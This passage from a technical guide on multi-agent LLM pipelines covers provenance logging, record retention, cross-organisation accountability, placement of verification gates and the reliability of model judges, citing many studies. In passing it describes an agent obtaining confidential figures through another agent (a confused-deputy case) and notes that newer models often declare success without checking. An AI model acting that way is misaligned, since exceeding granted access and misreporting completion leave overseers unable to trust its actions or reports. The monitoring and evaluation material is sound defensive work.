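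Software for building these graphs exists. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV, a web standard for describing provenance, to cover agents, tools and model calls. A developer adds a one-line marker to a function, and the software records the function's inputs and outputs and links tool runs to the model calls that informed them. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes a database of such records that people can query through a language model. Once someone finds the wrong figure, they can use a graph like this to find every report, note and message that used the table, which makes correcting them much easier.

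### How records fail

Keeping each agent's output but not its input, the most obvious way to record less, removes the evidence needed to tell whether the agent was given a bad source or misread a good one. Chen and colleagues judged that output-only logs left the cause unclear in at least 21% of 184 failures from an earlier benchmark.

Records can also be incomplete even when a system appears to save everything. Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see what each action left behind. The transcripts included messages, tool calls, results and changes of model. But OpenClaw did not permanently store the exact text sent to the model, which also included instructions, memory files and tool descriptions. Investigators could partly rebuild a memory file from the agent's recorded edits, but a user's direct edits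 to the file would not appear in the transcript.

An early 2026 version of OpenClaw deleted its runtime logs after 24 hours, and by default it kept entries in its register of sub-agents for no more than an hour. An engineer investigating a Friday run on Monday would have neither. Later versions may differ.

Summaries cause a less obvious loss of information. In long sessions, OpenClaw replaces earlier context with a summary, though it marks the place in the transcript. The model's logged reasoning may also be a summary, because providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini do not return the full text. Gruber and Hilgert found Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries informative, but an investigator sees only the part of the reasoning that the provider released.

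If three agents use one service account, the accounts database records the same name for all of them, so even a complete log may not show which one acted. Reid and colleagues describe a similar gap in agents that serve several people without recording which person each task was for. Individual credentials do not always show who initiated an action. When the researcher got confidential figures through the finance agent, the database would have correctly logged the finance agent, and only the message between the two agents would link the access to the researcher.

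Finally, teams may save the orchestrator's conversation but lose those of its sub-agents. The orchestrator usually receives a short result from each sub-agent, without the failed searches and discarded figures behind it. When the deadline cut off 18 of Kimi Code's 20 sub-agents, those 18 had returned nothing, so only their own records could show how far each had got.

### What full records cost

Suppose the report pipeline produces 1,000 reports a day, and each of its three agents makes ten model calls per report. An agent's first call contains 11,000 tokens of instructions and documents. Each later call sends all the earlier text again, plus 2,000 new tokens: the model's last output and a tool result, at 1,000 tokens each. The average input is then 20,000 tokens. With 1,000 tokens of output per call and about four bytes per token, the volume is:

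30 calls × 21,000 tokens × 4 bytes ≈ 2.5 MB per report, or 2.5 GB a day

Most of this is repetition. If the team stores each piece of text once and refers to it afterwards, each agent needs only 30,000 tokens per report, and the total falls to about 360 MB a day. Without this change, a year of records takes up about 920 GB, which would cost less than $20 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. A searchable index would cost more. If agents work through a browser and save a 500 KB screenshot with each call, the screenshots add 15 GB a day.

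For a text pipeline like this one, storage cost is a weak reason to discard inputs, but privacy is a stronger one. A trace copies whatever the agents read, which may include customers' emails or passwords left in a settings file. In the confused deputy case, the trace includes a confidential figure from the finance agent's reply, so anyone who can read traces can see it, even without access to the accounts.

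A team can reduce the exposure by keeping the text in a separate store with tighter access and deleting it sooner than the identifiers, times and checksums. Reid and colleagues also describe systems in which agents handle placeholders, and trusted software inserts the real values only for recipients with permission. But once the text is gone, a reviewer can see from the remaining fields that the researcher passed a table to the analyst, but not why it contained 460. The team should therefore keep the text for longer than errors usually take to surface, subject to any legal minimum or maximum. For quarterly reports, that probably means more than three months. Someone also needs to check that deletion works, because OpenClaw's "deleted" transcripts stayed on the disk under a new name.

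### Searching and grouping traces

Even without repetition, the pipeline above produces about 90 million tokens of text a day. At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 4,500 hours to read one day's output. Several tools therefore search traces and direct people to the parts worth reading.

The simplest search looks for a fixed pattern of text. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a scanner that finds "command not found" errors and lists the message and command for each one. Other scanners use a model to answer a question about the whole transcript, for example whether the agent refused a task fully, partly or not at all. In the report pipeline, a pattern search could find filings that list both revenue and total income, while a model could look for runs in which the researcher found two candidate figures but passed on only one.

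Docent, a tool from the research group Transluce, also groups similar traces, so that a person can read a few from each group instead of a random selection. *Transect* (2026), designed for long runs, puts the results of several scanners on one timeline, so a reader could see, for instance, whether an agent's repeated tool errors came before or after it changed its plan. Users can apply the same analysis to many runs, but *Transect* cautions that organising the evidence does not make a few observations statistically sufficient.

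The best evidence that these tools help comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which evaluated agents on several benchmarks and searched their logs with Docent. The search showed that an agent supplied with one benchmark, TAU-bench, had actual test problems among the worked examples in its prompt. The researchers had already finished evaluating that agent, and its accuracy scores had not exposed the leak. They removed its results.

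They also checked a sample of Docent's flags by hand. This tests whether the flags are right, but cannot show how many problems the tool missed. A team using such a tool should also read some traces that it did not flag.

### When the pipeline crosses organisations

So far we have assumed that one organisation can see the whole run. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the rules that all the interacting agents share, and visibility falls from one tier to the next.

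| Tier | Who sets the rules | What an investigator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | All the records, if the organisation kept them |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules, which they agree themselves or a platform sets | Their own records, plus whatever the rules require others to share |
| Open environments | No central body | Their own records and whatever others volunteer |

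An organisation can change tier without noticing. For example, if a customer starts using an AI assistant to contact a company's service agent, the company's system now includes an agent that the company does not govern.

Suppose the publisher of the reports replaces its researcher with a data supplier, whose own agent reads the filings. The publisher's log has the request and the answer, 460, and the supplier's log has page 41. Neither log alone is enough to find the misreading. The supplier may also change its model without telling the publisher. If the error rate then rose, the publisher's log would still show answers in the same format.

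A contract can solve part of this problem. It can require the supplier to keep its inputs, hand over the relevant records after a failure and give notice before changing models. It can also define terms. Reid and colleagues point out that a shared form does not help if the two sides interpret its fields differently, as they would if the supplier's "revenue" included income from selling a building. The publisher would still need a way to detect breaches. To check for unannounced model changes, it could regularly send the supplier a few filings with known answers. A sudden run of errors would be a reason to question the supplier, though the cause could equally be a new prompt or a fault in the supplier's software.

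Shared identifiers make it possible to join the two logs. Both sides record the same request number, and each agent has an identity that the other side can trace to an organisation. Each participant can also sign its part of the record cryptographically. As Reid and colleagues note, a signature proves that the participant committed itself to that account, not that the recorded action happened. The supplier could truthfully sign a record that its agent answered 460 even though the figure is wrong.

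Signing matters because either side could alter its log after a dispute begins. In the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed, Wang and colleagues found no mention of protecting traces against later changes, so a reader has to trust whoever holds the trace. A shared log that makes alterations visible would reduce the need for that trust.

Platforms can record what passes between participants. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase. A platform can also detect patterns across participants that none of them could see alone. The platform's log does not normally include what each agent read before acting, so finding the cause of a bad purchase still requires the agent's own trace.

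In open environments, nobody can require participants to keep logs or identify themselves. The technical standards for verifiable digital identities are mature, but Reid and colleagues report that no widely trusted body issues such identities to agents. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents, but people who host their own have no comparable issuer. An agent that behaves badly can return under another name. On Moltbook, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents.

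Cancelling an identity is also difficult without a central provider to notify everyone who might check it. Existing systems handle this by making credentials expire quickly, which works better for short tasks than for agents that run for months.

An organisation that deploys agents in such an environment can still record the exact message its agent received, when it arrived and from what address, any credential that came with it and whether that credential passed a check, and what the agent did next. These records are enough to reconstruct its own agent's conduct. If the sender had no verifiable identity, investigators may be unable to trace the message beyond the address.

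## Where along the chain to check outputs

In the report pipeline, the only check comes at the end, and the reviewer cannot open the filing. The team has three other options, each of which catches different errors. It could place a gate (a check that can block, correct or flag what passes) at a handoff, give the final reviewer the filing, or compare the finished report with the original request.

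| Where the check is | What it compares | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff from researcher to analyst | The table with the filing | Errors that the analyst or writer adds later |
| Handoff from analyst to writer | The percentages with a fresh calculation from the table | The 460, because the arithmetic is right |
| End, without the filing | The draft with the table | The 460, because the draft and the table agree |
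| End, with the filing | Every figure in the draft with the filing | Few wrong figures, but corrections mean redoing earlier work |
| End, against the original task | The draft with the request | A wrong figure in a report that otherwise meets the request |

### Fixed fields in place of free text

Structured handoffs are easier to check. The sending agent fills in named fields instead of writing a paragraph, so a program can confirm that each field is present and has the right type.

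Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights near a conference venue. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The text is accurate, but it leaves out the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form instead, those two fields would have been empty, and the booking agent would have stopped to ask for the missing details.

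The form shows when information is missing, but not whether a value is correct. In the report pipeline, 460 is a valid entry in a revenue field. A better form would also include a field for the label of the line the researcher copied. A program could then reject 460 if the label was "Total income".

Experiments suggest that a handoff's form alone only partly protects the restrictions it carries. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) passed a firm restriction through differently worded handoffs. A model auditing the handoffs found a loss in 28.3% of 120 cases when the message put a deadline before the restriction, and none when the restriction was passed on directly. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) compared five kinds of handoff, from free summaries to typed fields, in 36 scenarios. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Signed but Not Safe* that typed fields did not reliably beat free text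 in that comparison.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran their own test on 48 invented office tasks. An orchestrator read a request with two binding requirements and passed it on, two workers proposed settings, and a merging agent made the final decision. In one version, the orchestrator quoted each requirement word for word and translated it into a rule that a program could test. The versions with a check allowed one repair, then stopped the run if the decision still failed. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, a small model, with nobody tampering with the messages.

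| Handoff | Decision broke a requirement | Decision met every requirement | Run stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no check | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Fixed fields, no check | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0% |
| Fixed fields, checked by a model | 18.8% | 35.4% | 45.8% |
| Rules, checked by a program | 14.6% | 47.9% | 35.4% |

Fixed fields did keep the requirements from being lost in summaries. When another model shortened the handoff to 120 words, violations rose to 75.0% with free text but stayed at 56.2% with fields. Checking made a much bigger difference, though mostly by stopping bad decisions rather than producing more good ones.

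The program also depended on how the orchestrator interpreted the request. When the researchers supplied the correct rules themselves, no decision that broke a requirement got through. With two other models, fixed fields without a check did slightly better than program-checked rules. One of these models, gpt-oss-20b, broke a requirement in one of 36 tasks with fixed fields and in four with rules. These differences are too small to settle much, but they show that a check against the original task depends on the quality of its list of requirements.

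### The Hallucination Snowball experiment

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) makes the best-known argument for early gates. The paper's pipeline has the same four stages as the report pipeline, and its reviewer also works without the source documents. Singh and Pawar ran it on 140 questions about real company filings. After the researcher's stage, a program inserted 346 deliberate mistakes, or seeded errors, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

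The first experiment measured how easily two kinds of check could find the errors at each stage. One was a model judge, GPT-4o, which had no access to the correct values. The other was a program that compared numbers with reference values.

| Output checked | Model judge | Number matcher | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
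| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The reviewer's stage changed little, because the reviewer mostly edited.

Without the correct values, a judge has to rely on whether a figure looks plausible. When four other models checked the researcher's output, they found 71–98% of the altered percentages but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts. The report pipeline's 460 is less than 10% too high, a smaller change than the experiment made to any dollar amount, so such a judge would probably miss it more often than those amounts.

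The second comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the agents and the number matcher for the checks. Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline with no check, with a check after the last agent, and with a gate at every handoff.

| Result | No check | End check | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of seeded errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
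| Quality rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes: "When you verify matters more than whether you verify."

### Timing and the power to correct

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because the experiment cannot separate the effect of checking earlier from the effect of being able to correct errors. The gates came earlier and also sent corrections to the next agent. The end check could detect errors but had no way to get them corrected. The pipeline therefore produced its reports in the same way as with no check, and the 2.3-point gap between those two conditions is probably variation between runs.

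*VReAct* (2026), a design for checking agents, counts a check as verification only if the controlling software enforces the verdict, so that the agent cannot treat it as advice. By this standard, even the gates in the Snowball experiment were weak, because they attached a correction and relied on the next agent to use it. In 87 of 266 interventions, the wrong figure disappeared from the report but the right one never replaced it.

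A fairer comparison would let the end check send the report back. In the first experiment, the number matcher still flagged 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output. If that rate held here and the agents fixed everything flagged, at most about a third of the errors would remain. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a run with different agents and slightly stricter matching. It suggests that early gates would still do better, but by much less than 42 points.

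The gates also had reference values, which few deployed systems have, because a team that already had the correct revenue for every company would not need a researcher to find it. The nearest practical substitute is to extract the figure from the filing again by a separate method, though that method will sometimes be wrong too.

Finally, the agents were small models from 2024 and 2025, and a program chose the errors. A current model acting as analyst might question a strange figure more often. The experiment still supports the narrower claim that a gate can remove most wrong figures of this kind if it has good evidence, comes before the first calculation and can correct what it finds.

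### Why three gates caught little more than one

Singh and Pawar report that the three gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of errors, and multiply these escape rates to predict how many errors get past all three:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is measured on the errors that got past the earlier gates. The published rates appear to be shares of all 346 errors, including those the pipeline had already removed, which makes the third gate look worse than it was. Only 24.6% of the errors were still in the writer's draft when that gate ran. It caught 10.7% of the original total, or more than 40% of those that remained. The paper cites the gate's 89.3% miss rate as evidence that an error is almost impossible to recover once it is part of a narrative. The first experiment contradicts this, since the matcher found 65.0% of the errors in the writer's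 text.

The gates also tended to miss the same errors. The first gate missed about 85 of the 346. If the published rates were independent, the other two gates would have caught about 48 of those 85, but they caught only about five. All three gates together missed 23.1% of the errors, hardly fewer than the 24.6% that the first missed alone. The correct calculation uses the share of the first gate's misses that the later gates also missed, which was about 94%:

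0.246 × 0.94 ≈ 23.1%

Fewer errors than this survived in the final reports because some disappeared without any gate catching them. In the runs with no check, about 39% of errors disappeared.

A likely reason for the overlap is that all three gates ran the same program against the same reference values. If the program cannot match "71,200" with "$71.2B" at one handoff, it will probably fail at the next too. A second gate should therefore use different evidence. In the report pipeline, the first gate could compare the table with the filing's revenue line, and a later gate could compare the analyst's 15% rise with the 5% rise the company reports. The later gate would catch the 460 even if the first had accepted it.

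Before adding another gate, a team can estimate its value by running it on errors that the existing gates missed. Its detection rate on a fresh set of errors will usually overstate that value, because the set will include errors the existing gates would catch anyway.

### When later agents repair errors

Errors do not always get harder to remove as they move along a chain. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three models on topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. In the three-model chains, this score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, while factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

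They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The agents corrected 35% of them and reduced the error in another 19%, but left 21% unchanged and worsened 7%. The agents deleted 11%, so the final answers scored better partly because they contained less.

The order of the models also matters. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. Llama 3 had the lowest score for unsupported claims, so some of the improvement may come from which model wrote last. In tests that varied the order, chains ending with Llama 3 scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338.

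The Cascade study differed from the Snowball pipeline mainly in what later agents could see. Every agent in the Cascade study received the original prompt and could draw on general knowledge about the topic. Later agents in the Snowball pipeline had only the previous agent's text, and general knowledge is little help with one company's costs in one year.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) puts more weight on the first stage. The study ran a planner, an executor and a critic on 673 multiple-choice questions, using eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The planner's "plan" was a first answer to the question. It was wrong less than 1% of the time when Gemini answered programming questions, and 40% of the time when GPT-4o answered exam questions. Barrak calls the planner's error rate the strongest predictor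 of failure, and reports that later agents repaired errors at rates of only 1–10%.

Other figures in the paper imply more repair than this. On the exam questions, GPT-4o's first answer was wrong in 213 of 526 attempts, but the two pipelines that began with GPT-4o ended with only about 84 wrong answers. On logic questions, the number fell much less, from 162 to about 136. The executor and critic could see the original question, and in one of the two pipelines they were stronger models than GPT-4o.

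Barrak also compared simple pipelines with versions that used structured handoffs and recorded each stage. With three copies of Claude, the structured version scored up to 36 points higher on programming questions but almost the same on logic questions. The best structured pipelines scored at most about one point higher than Gemini alone.

These studies suggest that an early gate matters most when later stages don't have access to the source. If they have access to it and can use it, they may repair some errors without a gate. Passing the relevant page of the filing along with the table would therefore make sense in the report pipeline.

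### Errors in shared input

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared errors in one agent's input with errors in input shared by all agents. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a simple sequence, a debate and a hierarchy, on questions that required facts from several documents. A factual error in the shared input lowered average accuracy by 16–27 percentage points, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2–4 points.

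A team that can run only a few checks should therefore put them on whatever several agents read. In the report pipeline, this includes the text extracted from each filing and any shared note on how a company reports revenue. Singh and Pawar similarly recommend checking information before an agent writes it to long-term memory, and wherever the outputs of parallel agents merge.

The study's method, REPA, uses measurements of individual agents to predict how far an error will spread. The researchers run the same task with and without an error. For each agent, they measure how much of the difference between the two runs reaches its input and how much of that appears in its output. They then multiply these effects along each route to the final answer and add the results.

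Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number describes how much of an error's effect each step passes on. The writer receives the researcher's table directly, and half the effect of a wrong figure reaches the draft that way. The writer also receives the analyst's work, which carries 80% of the effect, and half of that reaches the draft. The total is 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.9. A gate between the analyst and the writer would block only the 0.4 that comes through the analyst, which is less than half the total, while a gate on the table would cover both routes.

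Yu and colleagues tested whether REPA could rank conditions by how strongly errors affected the final output. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a model fitted directly from the inserted error to the final output. REPA's correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. It predicted the size of the effect only slightly better than the direct model, with an average error of 0.22–0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25–0.26. REPA is therefore better for deciding which part of a pipeline to protect first than for forecasting a failure rate.

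The researchers also used their measurements to choose one agent to receive retrieved documents. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points compared with using no documents, and used 16% more tokens. It also beat giving the documents to the agents at the start of the workflow, on all three models and with fewer tokens, so the start of a chain is not always the best place to add evidence. But the pipelines were fairly weak. With one of the models, they answered only about a third of the questions correctly even with nothing disabled.

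### When a check at the end is enough

Checking only the final output can be enough if the check tests the result directly, nothing irreversible has happened, and there is still time to fix any problems. Code with good tests often meets these conditions. A test that runs the program can expose a fault whichever agent introduced it, and an agent can then change the code and run the test again.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven recent coding models. In four of these methods, a separate model reviewed the finished work, ran its own tests and sent its findings back for repair. This increased the share of tasks solved by 5.9–9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 3.9–6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues. The total cost was 1.13–1.25 times the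 original on Terminal-Bench and 1.00–1.04 times on SWE-bench Verified.

This check could get errors corrected, unlike the end check in the Snowball experiment. In one run, an agent had converted an old COBOL program to Python, and the new version had passed the agent's own tests. The reviewer tried a transaction that took a balance below zero and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original format left out. The agent fixed the error, and the program passed the benchmark's tests.

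Reminding the agents to check their work as they went along helped less, with gains of 3.5–5.4 points on Terminal-Bench and changes of −0.3 to 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. But the agents were checking their own work, so this comparison varies who does the checking as well as when it happens.

A team that relies on an end check should also start it early enough to leave time for at least one correction. In another run, the reviewer correctly reported that a program failed to clean up after a cancelled task, but the agent reached the 45-minute limit before it finished the repair.

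The tests have to come from the task as well, because an agent that misunderstands a request can write tests that confirm its misunderstanding. For a report, the equivalent of a good test is to compare every figure with the filing and check that the report covers the company, period and measure requested.

A check at the end is a poor choice when agents act during the run. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on a whole plan, on each action before it happens and on the completed trace. Checking the plan can stop harm before it starts, but requires a complete plan. Checking each action works for plans that change, but cannot cover actions the agent has not yet proposed. Checking the trace afterwards cannot prevent harm during the run. If the report pipeline emailed each figure to clients as soon as the researcher found it, a check on the finished report would come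 too late.

### What the checks cost

Checks run by simple programs add little delay. In the Snowball experiment, the three gates took about 0.9 seconds in total, while each agent took 3–5 seconds. Checks that call a model use more tokens. In the office tasks with no tampering, Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured 1.52 times as many tokens with a model as checker as with unchecked fields, and 1.22 times as many with program-checked rules. Barrak estimates that structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model and took roughly eight to ten times as long, though these figures include the extra agents as well as the handoffs.

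Handling false alarms can take more work than running the checks, especially if errors are rare. Suppose the report pipeline produces 1,000 reports a day, and 50 of them have a wrong figure at the first handoff. A gate that catches 75% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the good tables will flag about 38 bad tables and 19 good ones. If a person needs five minutes to review each flag and an hour to correct a published report, the gate takes under five hours of work a day and saves about 38. If only one table a day is wrong, the same gate still flags about 20 good tables, and it takes about 1.7 hours of work to save 45 minutes on average, not counting the harm that published errors do to readers.

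False alarms also add up across gates. Three gates that each wrongly flag 2% of good work will stop about 6% of correct reports if their mistakes are independent. On a related measure, only one of the Snowball gates' 266 interventions rejected a correct value, but those gates had reference values to compare against.

The gates may also have made the reports worse to read. The average quality rating was 3.93 with gates, 4.44 with the end check and 4.16 with no check. The end check could not change a report, so the difference between the last two ratings roughly indicates how much scores vary between runs. Some of the drop with gates is probably real, because they left gaps where the next agent failed to insert the correct figure. The rating also covered only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a wrong figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap. Putting the correct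 figure directly into the next agent's input should reduce both problems.

Gates can also malfunction. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an assistant for cars with 25 rule-based gates. Two gates can require conflicting changes and send a draft back and forth, so the software drops any requirement for actions that the assistant has already removed in revision. It also ignores any gate that crashes, which keeps a broken check from blocking a good reply but can let a bad one through. A team that chooses this design should log every crash, and a crash should stop the run if the next step is hard to undo, such as a payment.

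## Using models to review the work of other models

A program can confirm that the revenue figure came from the line labelled "Revenue", but it cannot easily check whether the draft's explanation of a 15% rise is consistent with the rest of the filing. That check requires close reading, and few teams have enough people to do it for 1,000 reports a day. Many teams therefore use a second model as the reviewer, in one of four ways.

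| Arrangement | What the reviewing model sees | Extra cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic agent inside the pipeline | The draft and usually the task, sometimes the conversation that produced the draft | One call per review, plus any revision | Errors it would have made itself; it can also spoil correct work |
| Judge of outputs | The finished result, perhaps with the request or a reference answer | One fairly short call per result | Misconduct during the run, and wrong inputs that lead to a consistent result |
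| Judge of whole traces | Inputs, tool calls and their results, as well as the output | One long call per run, or several | Small details in a long record |
| Vote among several judges | The same material, separately for each judge | One call per judge | Errors the judges have in common |

In the report pipeline, a trace judge would have the evidence to catch either the 460 or the researcher's request for a confidential figure.

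### Critics that rewrite the draft

A reviewer that can edit a model's work can introduce errors as well as fix them. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on 116 medium and hard programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, each wrote a solution to every problem. A reviewer, which could not run the code, then read the problem and the draft and returned the program either unchanged or revised. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

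| Writer | No review | Claude as reviewer | Codex as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones when it reviewed Codex's drafts. Codex fixed 3 and broke 13 when it reviewed Claude's. When most drafts already work, a reviewer has few errors to fix and many working programs it could break.

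Claude's review also raised the average cost of a Codex solution from 19 to 44 cents and the time from 39 to 112 seconds. Claude alone cost 23 cents, took 86 seconds and solved two more problems than the pair. A team considering a critic should therefore compare the reviewed output with both the unreviewed draft and the output of the best single model it could buy for the same money.

The critic may also be the same model that wrote the draft. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues that a model reviewing its work in the same conversation is anchored by its earlier reasoning, and recommends a new session that contains only the finished work. The evidence is mixed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later paper by the same author, scored reviewers on F1, which combines the share of errors they find with the share of their reports that are correct. New-session reviews scored 28.6%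 and same-session reviews 27.1%, which is not a significant difference. A second review in the same session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a new-session review. A new session is still a sensible default because it takes little effort to start.

### Judging outputs with and without an answer key

Output judges do well when they have the right answer to compare with. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, used a judge built on Qwen3-32B to compare agents' answers with reference answers. On 300 answers that people also labelled, 96% of those the judge accepted were correct (precision), and it accepted 93% of the correct ones (recall). These figures imply that it accepted 7 of 95 wrong answers, an escape rate of about 7%.

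A working pipeline seldom has reference answers. Song tested reviewers without reference answers on 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. Each piece contained five seeded errors. All the reviewers in this table saw only the finished work. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a seeded error, and recall is the share of seeded errors that the reviewer found.

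| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% |

Even GPT-5.4 had an escape rate of about 60%. The reported precision is probably too low, because genuine errors that had not been seeded counted as false alarms. A program matched the reports with the seeded errors, and Song did not check its matches by hand. Song also could not verify the Claude results against the model's original output. The exact ranking is therefore uncertain, but the gap between these results and those of a judge with an answer key is very large.

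### Judging whole traces

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs in which agents operated phone apps. Two to four people labelled each run a success or a failure, and discussed any disagreement. The best LLM judge matched the final label in 90.9% of runs. Pairs of people agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion, so the judge was about as reliable as a person on the simple question of whether the agent completed its task.

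More elaborate judges did no better than a simple one that received the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. With GPT-5-mini, the simple judge used 3,500 tokens a run and was right 90.8% of the time. Another method, which supplied every screenshot and detailed guidelines, used 21,900 tokens and was right 90.6% of the time. The simple judge's accuracy was 2.4–7.0 points lower when it saw only the last screenshot. Wang, Gu and colleagues also found that, among the runs nearly every method misjudged, one underlying model mostly rejected successful runs, while another mostly accepted failures. A team using a judge to catch errors needs to know which of these mistakes its judge tends to make, and overall accuracy does not show that.

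*ClawTrack* (2026) tested more detailed judgements by having Claude Opus 4.8 and three experts score 50 turns of agents' work on four aspects. Claude's scores agreed with the experts' average with a kappa of 0.851, compared with 0.874 among the experts. Agreement was slightly lower on whether the agent had verified its results well enough, which is unfortunate because newer models often declare success without checking.

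Longer runs are harder to judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes traces of hundreds of steps towards tens of subgoals, in which the value of each step depends on what came before. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists three weaknesses to test for: preferring longer traces, overlooking calls to tools that do not exist, and overlooking wrong values passed to a tool. The researcher's 460 is similar to the wrong values in the last item, because it is a single error in a long and otherwise orderly record. Judging whether a run succeeded, finding the faulty step and raising an alarm during a run are different tasks, so good results on one are weak evidence about the others.

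Agreement figures for trace judges can mislead too. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge and an automatic check each assessed whether the trace supported the agent's answer, and they agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the judge accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the automatic check 20.9%, and two reviewers accepting answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. The same problem arises when nearly all of a team's runs succeed, because a judge that approves everything will agree with people most of the time.

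### Taking a vote

One possible remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take the majority answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

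The judges often made mistakes on the same items, which made their votes partly redundant. Kohli estimated how many independent votes they were worth with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. The nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

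On the first set of questions, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a team does not know in advance which judge will be best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the first set, so the vote did protect against choosing a poor one, though it required running nine judges instead of one.

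All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 sentence pairs, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. Independent judges of this accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. People disagree about some of these pairs, so the numbers will not transfer directly to code or financial reports.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Model reviewers can miss the same errors, as the gates in the Snowball experiment did. Suppose two reviewers check work containing 1,000 errors, and each misses 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, 40 errors (4%) get past both. If the second reviewer misses 60% of the 200 errors that the first missed, 120 (12%) get past both. Testing each reviewer separately would show the same 20% miss rate in both cases.

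In Song's data, the reviewers' misses overlap more than they would if they were independent, but not completely. In one round, a new session of Claude missed 94 of the 150 seeded errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. They had 65 missed errors in common, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the overlap on a much larger scale, with over 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

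This 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it differs from the 60% in the illustration, and a team should not use it to calculate a joint escape rate. It does explain why errors can look like confirmation. If two agents extract different wrong revenue figures, the team can see from the disagreement that it needs to check the filing, but if both extract the same wrong figure of 460, their agreement seems to support it.

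Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When they used one model's answers to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder for another model to catch.

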